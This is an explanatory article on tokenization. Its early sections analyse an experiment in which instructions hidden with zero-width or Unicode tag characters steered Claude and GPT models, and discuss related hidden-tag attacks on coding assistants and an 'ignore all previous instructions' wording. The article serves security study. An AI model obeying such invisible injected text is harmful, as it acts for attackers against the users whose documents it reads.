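The first two columns of figures show how often each model followed the hidden text, averaged over all eight conditions. The last two compare the hiding methods, averaged over runs with and without code.

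| Model | Without code execution | With code execution | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Code execution helps because the model can write a short program that converts the hidden characters exactly. Without it, the model has to recognise each hidden letter from its tokens, and with the zero-width code it also has to group dozens of nearly identical characters correctly.

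Graves's results show that tools did little without hints, although he calls access to tools the dominant factor. With neither tools nor hints, no model followed the hidden text in more than 1.1% of cases. With tools but no hints, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. The most susceptible combinations of model and hiding method reached 98 to 100%, but only with both tools and hints.

The averages in the table obscure this, because six of the eight conditions included hints. If the conditions were equal in size, which is roughly true, Sonnet's 71.2% is

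0.75 × (rate with hints) + 0.25 × (rate without hints)

The rate without hints was between 0% and 11%, so the rate with hints must have been between about 91% and 95%. The 71.2% figure combines these two very different situations and isn't representative of either.

### Ability and obedience

Hidden text is a fair test of reliability because the person asking sees the same question with or without it. But Graves also changed the system prompt when he added hints, so only the conditions without hints test whether invisible characters alone change a model's answer.

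A model that follows the hidden text after a hint may not be making a mistake. The developer has told it that the question contains an encoded instruction, and often how to read it, so complying could be a reasonable reading of what the developer wants. Graves accepts most of this. He says the results with hints measure whether models can decode invisible text when prompted, while those without hints measure "spontaneous susceptibility".

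The distinction also matters for security, because an attacker who hides text in a web page or an email usually controls only that document, as in the conditions without hints. To put a hint in the system prompt, the attacker would have to influence the model's other instructions, for example through the description of a tool the model uses. That is possible, but the hint would be visible text that a person might notice.

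Low rates without hints are only partly reassuring. An attacker who can plant the same text on thousands of pages doesn't need it to work every time, so 11% would be enough. Rehberger has also shown that hidden tags can steer coding assistants whose users gave them no decoding rules. He reports working examples rather than success rates, so his results don't contradict Graves's low figures, but they show that trivia questions are not the worst case. A coding assistant often has to follow instructions in the files it reads, whereas a model rarely needs to look for instructions to answer a trivia question.

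The effect of the fourth condition's "ignore all previous instructions" wording varied by model, although Graves concludes that it generally reduces compliance compared with the plain wording. Compliance fell for Opus (from 32.0% to 23.9%) and GPT-5.2 (from 11.8% to 6.1%), but rose for Sonnet (from 43.7% to 59.6%) and GPT-4o-mini (from 0.3% to 2.7%). The change for Haiku was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the aggressive wording always came with full decoding rules, while the average for the plain wording appears to include the conditions without hints. Sonnet may have complied more often because it had more help. The same imbalance makes the drop for Opus and GPT-5.2 more convincing, since they complied less often despite the help.

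### Problems with the figures

In one passage, Graves ranks the models by rates he labels "tools ON", which don't match his main table: Sonnet 47.4%, Opus 30.1%, Haiku 25.0%, GPT-5.2 10.3% and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%. These rates look like averages over runs with and without tools. Haiku's two rates in the table, 0.8% and 49.2%, average exactly 25.0%, and the other models' averages are close to their rates in the ranking. The table is the better source for the effect of code execution.

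The error doesn't change the order of the models, but it does affect Graves's claim that all ten differences between pairs of models are statistically significant. With code execution, Opus and Haiku differ by only 1.9 percentage points. Each rate is based on roughly 720 answers, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points. The answers are also repeated attempts at the same 30 questions, which makes them weaker evidence than answers to 720 separate questions would be.

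Graves's automatic grading missed some correct answers. On the control questions, which had no hidden text, accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%. Haiku's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it had code execution, a drop Graves attributes to long-winded answers that the grading program failed to match. The program may also have missed some answers that followed the hidden text, and it counted answers containing both the visible and the hidden answer as partial, so the models may have followed the hidden text somewhat more often than the reported rates show.

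Graves also doesn't report how often models answered the visible question correctly in the conditions without hints. Comparing that rate with the control's would show whether the invisible characters disrupted the answers even when the model ignored their message. He has published his raw data, so somebody could still make the comparison.

### Why the providers differ

With code execution and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the messages in the zero-width code but almost none of those in tags. Opus followed every tag message under the second and third conditions, but only 48 to 68% of those in the zero-width code. Graves suggests that this difference comes from the companies' tokenizers. OpenAI's might give zero-width characters distinct tokens but merge the tag characters, and Anthropic's might do the reverse. He didn't inspect the tokenizers to test this hypothesis.

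Haiku's results fit this explanation poorly, because Haiku followed slightly more messages in the zero-width code than in tags. If the Claude models share a tokenizer, the tokenizer can't be the whole reason for Opus's preference. It is also unclear how merging would make the tag messages unreadable. A merged token still stands for a particular string of characters, although a model that had rarely seen the token might not be able to identify the string.

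Rehberger's *Amp Code*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, offers a simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's result, which is that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model. Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, where such removal would apply, and one would expect a rate like the observed 0.1%, even with full decoding rules, if the message never arrived. However, Rehberger's statement is an outsider's observation, not an announcement by OpenAI. One could test this by sending GPT-5.2 the same question with and without a tag message and comparing the number of input tokens. If the message added none, removal would be the likelier explanation.

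### Other products and later changes

Nobody appears to have repeated Graves's experiment on the models that have replaced his five, but the security company FireTail ran a smaller test of hidden text on several chat products in 2025. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Rehberger agrees about Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's models, but lists Claude among those that follow hidden tags. Both could be right, because a chat product may include safeguards that the same model lacks when another company builds it into a coding assistant.

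Developers have responded in different ways. In 2024, Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw that had let attackers use invisible text to steal data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to remove tag characters before text reaches a model. Google dismissed FireTail's report as social engineering (manipulating people) and left the responsibility with users, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). Leaving it with users is hard to justify because they can't see the text.

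Two Anthropic products handled invisible characters differently in the same week. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes hidden instructions that had worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When Rehberger tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused to follow the instructions, but the claude.ai website had no such protection at about that time. He couldn't tell whether the change in Claude Code was a deliberate fix or an accident.

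## What token density does to accuracy, cost and context length

Unusual characters can raise the price of processing a text, even if the model interprets every word correctly, because companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can process at once, and the instructions, the document and the model's reply must all fit inside it. Because a model generates one token at a time, a reply with more tokens takes longer.

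The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. When a word is split into small pieces, the model loses the familiar token for the whole word but may get more direct information about its letters.

### The price of an altered contract

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 understood the heavily altered consulting contract in the February 2026 test by paultendo, so the test shows the cost of extra tokens separately from any loss of accuracy. In ordinary letters, the prompt with the contract took 881 tokens for GPT-5.2. After he replaced 57% of the lowercase letters, it took 4,567:

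4,567 ÷ 881 ≈ 5.2

For Sonnet, the token count rose from 975 to 5,209, a factor of 5.3. Altering only 16 key words added 80 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 95 for Sonnet, or five to six tokens per altered word. This lengthened the prompt by 9 to 10%.

paultendo concludes that an attacker could multiply a company's bill by five, which he calls "Denial of Spend". But his counts cover only the input. The model writes its review in ordinary letters, so the altered contract doesn't make the review itself any longer, and companies commonly charge more for each output token than for each input token. Suppose that input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $8 (both prices are invented), and that each review is 1,000 tokens long. The table shows the cost of reviewing a thousand such contracts with GPT-5.2's token counts.

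| Contract | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | $1.76 | $8.00 | $9.76 |
| 57% of lowercase letters replaced | $9.13 | $8.00 | $17.13 |

The bill rises by a factor of about 1.8. More generally, if the input accounts for a share *a* of the original bill and its token count grows by a factor *k*, then

new bill ÷ old bill = 1 + *a* × (*k* − 1)

In this example *a* is 0.18. It is higher for longer documents, because a summary doesn't grow in proportion to the contract. A token is commonly estimated at about 0.75 of an English word, so a 100-page contract of 50,000 words would take about 67,000 tokens. If the review is still 1,000 tokens long, the input makes up 94% of the bill, which then rises almost fivefold. The claim of a fivefold bill is therefore roughly right for long contracts, but the contract in the test was only 95 lines long.

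The formula also assumes that the model produces the same amount of output for both versions. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer usually pays for it. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which tested how well models match emojis to the feeling of a text, Grok-4-Fast averaged 294.7 output tokens per Bangla text but only 2.6 emojis. The other seven systems averaged between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. If look-alike characters make a model reason for longer, the bill will rise further, but paultendo's input counts don't measure that effect.

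### How much text still fits

The longest document that fits in a context window, measured in characters, is

window size in tokens ÷ token density

Based on GPT-5.2's token counts, a 128,000-token window would hold 145 copies of the ordinary prompt (128,000 ÷ 881) but only 28 of the altered one (128,000 ÷ 4,567). Altered text would therefore have to be about 81% shorter than ordinary text to fit in the same window. The real limit is lower for both, because the reply also takes up space.

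The 100-page contract would fill about half of this window in ordinary letters. With the same share of letters replaced, it would need about 346,000 tokens, or 2.7 times the window, though a model with a million-token window could still take it. Some programs reject a document that is too long, while others cut off the end or divide it into parts. If a program cuts off the last 60 pages without warning, the review will leave out the clauses on those pages, even though the model can read every look-alike character.

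Replacing the look-alikes with plain letters before the text reaches the model removes the extra cost; paultendo reports that the factor fell from 5.2 to 1.0. He also suggests rejecting or flagging any document that has far more tokens than expected for its length in bytes. That could work for a service that handles only English contracts, but text in other languages can have a high token density without any tampering.

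### Languages

In *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Their measure, the tokenization premium, compares translations of the same sentences:

premium = average of (tokens in the other language ÷ tokens in English)

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied this measure to 997 sentences in 200 languages. Shan, spoken mainly in Myanmar, had a premium of 19. Among languages with few speakers, those in the Latin alphabet mostly had low premiums and those in other scripts had high ones. Tamasheq, a Tuareg language, had the largest drop in premium when written in Latin letters instead of the traditional Tifinagh script. Hindi, Bangla and Urdu also had high premiums, despite having many speakers.

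Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 20 African languages with English. The average premium was 3.31 with OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer and 2.38 with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, the best of those tested. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median was 1.88, but the premium was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara written in N'Ko, a West African script.

Users of such a language pay more for both the question and the reply, and they wait longer for the reply. The owner of the altered contract avoids the extra cost and delay in the reply, because the review comes back in ordinary letters. Somide calculates that a context window can hold as little as 11% of the text it would hold in English.

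Some of these costs are probably too high, because Somide calculates the premium for expressing the same meaning from tokens per word, which works only if both languages use the same number of words. The Zulu for "I love you" is one word, *ngiyakuthanda*. Suppose it takes five tokens and the English takes three. Zulu then has five times as many tokens per word (5 compared with 1), but the Zulu sentence costs only 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 times as much. The measure by Petrov and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares whole sentences.

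The gaps are smaller within Europe. According to Somide, *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* found about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese, and the languages ranked in nearly the same order for different types of text.

Measuring tokens per byte instead of per character can reverse a comparison between languages. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Bangla had fewer input tokens per byte than English (1.11 versus 1.45) but twice as many per character (2.93 versus 1.45), because the Bangla text averaged 2.64 bytes per character (1.11 × 2.64 ≈ 2.93). So a limit on tokens per byte, like the one paultendo proposes, could allow Bangla text that a limit on tokens per character would flag.

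The English figure in that comparison, 1.45 tokens per character, is suspiciously high. Ordinary English has around 0.25, so the count seems to include instructions sent with each short text. If so, the comparison shows how the unit matters, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much denser Bangla is than English.

### Tokenizers, text types and emoji

Token density also varies within English. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenizers on eight types of text, including essays, technical papers, computer code, digits of π and emoji. For each type they averaged 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters. With most tokenizers, essays or code had nearly ten times as many characters per token as emoji. Essays also had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

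The tokenizers differed by up to 100% on emoji and numbers, and by 20 to 50% on the other types. Two models with the same advertised context window can therefore hold different amounts of text, and a model with a lower price per token may not be cheaper if its tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text.

The rule of 0.75 words per token is also only a rough guide. Roberts and colleagues found an average closer to 0.6 for DeepSeek and Mistral across the 10,000 most common English words. Claude and Gemini were well above 0.75 for the most common 5,000. The averages fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 for words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, so a contract full of unusual legal terms could take many more tokens than the 67,000 estimated above. The study covered tokenizers for models up to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, and later models may differ.

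In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in an essay, a few at a time. The number of characters per token fell exponentially, so the first replacements had the largest effect. This is probably because the first replacement in a word breaks up a long token, while later ones often fall in a word already split into shorter tokens.

A tokenizer can represent equally ordinary characters very differently. The five skin-tone modifiers for emoji, for example, are code points that change the colour of the emoji before them. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) found that the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-3B uses three tokens for each modifier, while that of Mistral-v0.3-7B uses five for the darkest and two for each of the others. One possible explanation is that Mistral's tokenizer adds one token at the start in every case and, having no single token for the darkest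 modifier, uses one for each of its four bytes. A few extra tokens hardly affect the price of a message.

### Can a model see the letters inside a token?

A model must have learned a single-token word's spelling during training to count its letters. Letters might be easier to count in a word split into several tokens, because each token contains fewer of them.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested this idea in October 2026 on eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which ranged from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used six tasks:

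- count the characters in a string
- say whether a string contains a given letter
- say whether it reads the same backwards
- find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another (the edit distance)
- pick the longest string from a list
- copy out the text between two character positions in a long document

For the first five tasks, the researchers compared English words with random strings of lowercase letters, generating one string of the same length for each word in their source list. The random strings were denser, at 0.542 tokens per character compared with 0.344 for the English words. Each model saw zero, one or four worked examples before the question. Some models ran in "thinking" mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering, some ran without it, and some ran both ways.

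Of 197 comparisons between English and random text, 25 showed a statistically significant difference, and random text was easier in 23 of those. The two exceptions were Gemma 4 31B on edit distance and DeepSeek-R1-32B on picking the longest string, each in one setting. The table shows accuracy at counting characters, with four worked examples and without thinking.

| Model | English words | Random strings |
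|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.0% |

These results are evidence against the view that higher token density makes a model less accurate. The strings with more tokens were usually easier, except for the smallest model. Length does not explain the difference, because the random strings were as long as the others.

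Larni and colleagues go further and name the tokenizer as the cause. They argue that the letters of random strings are more visible to the model because each token contains fewer letters. As further evidence, they report that accuracy at counting the letters of English words, with no worked examples and no thinking, fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. In thinking mode, it fell from 100% to 75%.

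But this decline doesn't support their explanation. If long tokens hide letters, one-token words should be among the hardest for their length, but they were the easiest group. Word length is a more obvious cause. The one-token group included "getter" and "terminal", which have six and eight letters. English words in the study averaged about 3.2 letters per token, so a six-token word would have about 19 letters. A model has more chances to lose count over 19 letters than over six, however the tokenizer splits the word.

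Length also undermines another of their comparisons. Accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, in every group that contained both. But random strings averaged only 1.9 letters per token. At the average rate for each set, a three-token random string has about 6 letters, while a three-token English word has 9 or 10. The researchers matched lengths across the two full sets but report no control for length within each token-count group, where the random strings would generally be shorter.

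Larni and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. Gemma 4 counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and which the tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". The researchers say that nearly all such errors occur inside tokens of several letters, but the model's answer is a single number, which doesn't show which token caused the mistake. Most English words contain such tokens, including words that the models counted correctly.

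The groups may also be small. The one-token result comes from 43 correct answers out of 44, and the paper's text doesn't give the size of the group with six or more tokens.

A larger test supports the length explanation, at least for counting. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text and tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. They calculated how correct answers correlated with word length and with token count. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly linear decline in accuracy, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

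| Task | Word length | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Count the different letters | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Find the first place a letter occurs | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Find the last place a letter occurs | −0.19 | −0.04 |

In all four tasks, errors were more strongly related to length than to token count. The tasks differ from counting every letter in a word but require similar skills.

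The results on tasks about position give more support to the idea that tokens hide letters. For these tasks, Uzan and Pinter also measured the length of the token containing the target letter. Its average correlation with correct answers was −0.23 for finding the letter's first occurrence and −0.15 for finding the last, so models were somewhat worse at locating letters inside long tokens. These are simple correlations, and longer words tend to contain longer tokens, so word length may explain part of this result too.

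The overall advantage of random strings in SyntaxBench therefore remains unexplained. One plausible explanation is that their letters are more visible to the model. Another is that a model may rely on imprecise recall for familiar words but count characters for nonsense strings. To separate the two, researchers could compare English words of the same length that split into different numbers of tokens. A better test would keep each word the same and change only how it is split.

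Models can also overcome the difficulty by spelling words out. In thinking mode, with four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B counted the characters correctly in all 400 strings, half of them English. The extra reasoning can use many tokens. In the same setting, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote an average of 274 thinking tokens to count the characters in one short string. It averaged 1,555 for each edit-distance question and answered only 37.5% of them correctly.

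Thinking didn't always help. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. None of the models could reliably copy text from given character positions in a long document. The best, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 6.75% with four worked examples. An ordinary program can do this task exactly, so a model that can run code doesn't need to count thousands of characters itself.

### Density and accuracy across languages

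Models often do worse in languages that take more tokens, but the tokens may not be the cause. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with tokens per word across 16 languages, separately for each model and school subject. Four of the seven results for elementary mathematics show how much the relationship varied.

| Model | Change in accuracy per extra token per word | Share of variation explained |
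|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 points | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −6.6 points | 13% |
| Phi-4 | −12.5 points | 47% |
| Aya 23 35B | −7.9 points | 52% |

Only the results for Phi-4 and Aya were statistically significant. Tokens per word explained between 0% and 52% of the variation in accuracy across the 50 combinations of model and subject, and less than 10% in 14 of them. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

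Even a strong relationship between token density and accuracy wouldn't show that density caused the errors. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that developers train the tokenizer and the model on similar text, so a language that is rare in that text tends to split into more tokens, and the model also learns less of it. Density and accuracy would then be related even if density had no effect.

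Statisticians test for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two quantities after allowing for a third. Write *D* for density, *A* for accuracy and *T* for the amount of training text. The partial correlation is zero when

r(*D*, *A*) = r(*D*, *T*) × r(*A*, *T*)

Suppose, hypothetically, that token density has a correlation of −0.8 with the amount of training text, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with it. The amount of training text alone could then fully account for a correlation of −0.6, the product of the two, between density and accuracy.

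*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measured how strongly a model's internal vectors represented its "assistant" character in 30 languages. In languages with more tokens per character, this representation was weaker (correlation of −0.76) and less similar to the English one (−0.88). Density didn't fully explain these differences, because a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, still predicted both measures after allowing for density. However, the study didn't test whether the model's answers were correct, and a language's share of web pages is only a rough guide to what the model read in training.

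When Roberts and colleagues translated essays into other languages, they found no significant correlation between characters per token and a language's share of Common Crawl, a source of training text. One reason may be that a tokenizer can encode a rare language written in Latin letters using pieces it learned from English or French.

*LAMB* (2026) compared how models with 12 different tokenizers handle Latin. Those that used fewer tokens per word tended to score higher at labelling parts of speech (a correlation of −0.94) and recognising names (−0.80). *LAMB* notes that part of this may come from overlap between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. The LAMB model, whose tokenizer was trained on a different collection of text, is an exception. It uses the most tokens per word of any of the models built for Latin but also scores high.

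Tests can also be harder in one language than in another. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as counting words and the parts of characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.7% in English, 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean. The researchers attribute the gap to a combination of training data, tokenizers and the structure of the writing systems. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the tokenizer, because finding the parts of a Chinese character is a different task from finding the letters of an English word.

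The same confusion of causes can arise outside comparisons between languages. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the latitude and longitude of about 48,000 towns and cities. Its errors were larger for names with fewer characters per token. They suggest that names common in the training text take fewer tokens and also belong to places the model has learned more about. A different tokenizer could encode an obscure village's name as a single token, but the training text would still contain very little about its location.

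## What happens when the same text is split into different tokens

Replacing letters with look-alikes or translating a text changes more than its token density. Researchers can avoid this by giving a model the same characters split into different tokens.

They can do this because a vocabulary usually allows several splits of one string. The toy vocabulary from the byte-pair example contains e, h, n, o, t, "ot", "not" and "hot", so it allows three splits of "note".

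| Split | Tokens | Token density |
|---|---|---|
| not, e | 2 | 0.50 |
| n, ot, e | 3 | 0.75 |
| n, o, t, e | 4 | 1.00 |

The tokenizer always produces "not, e" because it applies its joins in a fixed order. Researchers call this the canonical tokenization, referred to here as the "normal split". All three splits decode to the same four code points.

For longer words it is easier to count from the end. Let W(i) be the number of ways to split whatever follows the first i letters. Nothing follows the fourth letter, so W(4) = 1. Only "e" follows the third, so W(3) = 1, and W(2) = 1 because "te" is not in the vocabulary. After the "n", the next token can be "o" or "ot", so W(1) = W(2) + W(3) = 2. At the start it can be "n" or "not", which gives

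W(0) = W(1) + W(3) = 2 + 1 = 3

The counts for separate words multiply, so ten words with three splits each can together be split in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. A program can use the counts to pick a split at random. For "note", it chooses "n" as the first token two times in three and "not" one time in three, which makes all three splits equally likely.

Researchers mainly run this test on open-weight models because most commercial services accept text rather than token numbers. An alternative split is both denser and unfamiliar to the model, which trained almost entirely on normal splits, so a fall in accuracy could come from either the density or the unfamiliarity.

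Models sometimes produce alternative splits themselves. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes "nobody" as "no" and "body", although its tokenizer has a single token for the word. When they converted 400-token texts back into characters and tokenized them again, at least one token differed in 53% of English texts from Llama-2-7B and 66% of Chinese texts from Qwen2.5-7B. Fewer than 1 token in 150 was affected, but a mismatch is more likely to occur somewhere in a long text. If a program stores a conversation as text and tokenizes it again for the next reply, the model may receive its own words in a different split.

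### How much accuracy survives

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models on 20 benchmarks covering school science, mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They used random splits finer than the normal one, and splits with one token per character. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept. With random splits, Qwen kept 93.4%, a relative drop of 6.6%.

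| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is remarkable for a model that had trained on a different split of nearly every word. OLMo's is worse than it looks, because a model that understands nothing can still guess. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options each, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when each character was a token. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing alone would earn 25%. Measured above that level, it kept

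(32.4 − 25) ÷ (77.0 − 25) ≈ 14%

The same correction barely affects Qwen, which fell only from 86.4% to 83.8%.

The models with higher normal scores also retained more of those scores, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be more robust. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because it comes from only three models, all small by current standards.

The researchers tested whether finer splits do more damage by running byte-pair encoding but skipping each join with a set probability. Skipping more joins split the text into more tokens, and the average score fell as the number of tokens rose. This is better evidence that splitting lowers scores than any comparison between languages, because the text stayed the same.

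### Tasks that improve

Zheng and colleagues also built four tasks on which they expected a different split to help, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. They used one token per character for everything except the arithmetic.

| Task | Normal split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
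| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The letter-counting result comes close to the test that SyntaxBench lacked, since only the way each word was split changed. It supports the idea that tokens hide letters, at least for this model. But the gain was only 7 points, and the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when every letter had its own token.

Arithmetic accuracy nearly doubled because the numbers were split in different places, with no change in token density. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The researchers grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. Both versions have four tokens, but grouping from the right always puts the final three digits in the last token, so the groups of two numbers line up for addition even if one number is longer.

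A finer split doesn't help with every spelling task. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, tests how well models manipulate letters, words and sentences. Llama's score on it fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when each character was its own token, though the extra information about letters may have helped with some questions.

### What a model makes of a broken word

These results suggest that a model's knowledge of a word is not tied to one row in its table of vectors. They are consistent with Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which models rebuilt split words in their early layers.

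Zheng and colleagues found that models recognise words split into characters but treat them as misspelt. They tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model, trained further on examples of requests and replies. When asked to repeat a word and correct any typing errors, the base model succeeded with 90.8% of words split into characters and the tuned model with 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model a correctly spelt word split into characters and a real misspelling split into its usual tokens, and asked which was wrong. The base model picked the misspelling 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers describe both results as random, although with 500 words the tuned model's is probably a little better than chance.

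Base and tuned models differ far more in what they write. Given a question in single characters, base models tended to produce replies such as "I aam glade tio hear", as if continuing in the style of a bad speller, while tuned models answered in ordinary English. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its output. The share was 0.79 with the usual markers between request and reply, and 0.07 without any markers. It was only 0.18 when the researchers cut ordinary replies in two and labelled the halves as request and reply, so markers alone weren't enough. The model apparently has to learn that its reply need not imitate the text before it.

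### Other languages

English is probably the easiest case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six benchmarks, with five random splits of each text. The table shows the average relative drop in performance.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
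| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's relative drops are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues measured in English. The benchmarks also differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi found English more stable than languages such as German, French and Portuguese within their own tests. Chinese can be an exception. On two Chinese benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 2 to 4 points when each character was its own token, perhaps because a Chinese character is often a whole word.

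Performance dropped more in languages whose normal split uses more tokens per word. The model was trained on the normal split, however dense, and the alternatives were almost absent from its training, so the larger drops don't show that dense tokenization makes a model worse at those languages in everyday use. The model may also have learned less about languages that are rare in its training text, leaving it less able to recognize a word from unfamiliar tokens.

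Ghosh and Jyothi left the nine languages with the highest token density out of the comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so there was too little left to split further.

Earlier work that Ghosh and Jyothi cite found, in English, that unusual splits can also weaken a model's safety training.

### When the normal split cuts in the wrong place

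A normal split can also mislead a model if the tokens cut across the words the writer intended. Spaces usually prevent this in English, but Chinese has none. In one Chinese test sentence, the string 海参加工作坊 means "sea cucumber processing workshop" when divided into 海参 (sea cucumber), 加工 (processing) and 作坊 (workshop). But the middle four characters also spell 参加 (take part) and 工作 (work). If the tokenizer groups them that way, no token matches any of the intended words.

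The example comes from *Tokenization Matters!* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who wrote 44 such questions in Chinese and 14 in English. They had to leave spaces out of the English ones, so that "movestable", for instance, can become "move" and "stable" instead of "moves" and "table". The English questions therefore test how models handle missing spaces rather than ordinary sentences.

The researchers then generated more Chinese questions automatically:

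1. They searched the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen-7B for pairs of words that form a third word, the "trap", where they meet. This produced about 1.76 million pairs.
2. They drew 8,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 write a sentence and a question for each.
3. They kept a question only if the trap appeared as a token both in Qwen-7B's split of the sentence and in its split of the answer. This left 894.
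4. They chose 231 of these by hand.

The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Model | 44 handwritten questions | 231 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-max | 88.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 32.5% |

These rates are a poor measure of how often a model misreads ordinary Chinese, because Wang and colleagues kept the questions that were likely to cause errors. The English set has only 14 questions, which is too few for firm comparisons. Llama-3-70B got 9 of them wrong on the researchers' own computers and 6 wrong through an online service.

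It is also unclear how many of the errors come from the tokenizer. Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B have the same Chinese vocabulary. Wang and colleagues checked the questions that only the larger model answered correctly and found that both models had received the same bad split, so a capable model can often recover the intended words. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary from Qwen-7B, so its tokenizer won't always make the bad splits that the questions were designed to cause in Qwen's, yet GPT-4o got a third of the generated questions wrong. Some sentences may be ambiguous, and GPT-4 failed on many that it had written itself.

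Zheng and colleagues' method would let researchers test whether the split causes the errors. They could give an open-weight model the same sentence with the token boundaries in the intended places and check whether the errors disappear. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, or results on these questions for models newer than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-max.

### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

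Sometimes the normal split of a string is a single token and the model still can't read it. Developers often build the tokenizer from a smaller or different collection of text than they use to train the model. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text, so the model never learns a useful vector for that token.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. The toy tokenizer needed "ot" to build "not" and "hot", but it never produces "ot" when it splits "not", "hot" and "note". A model trained on only those words would have a row for "ot" and never use it. Real vocabularies also contain such fragments, such as "TheNitrome", which remains from building the username "TheNitromeFan".

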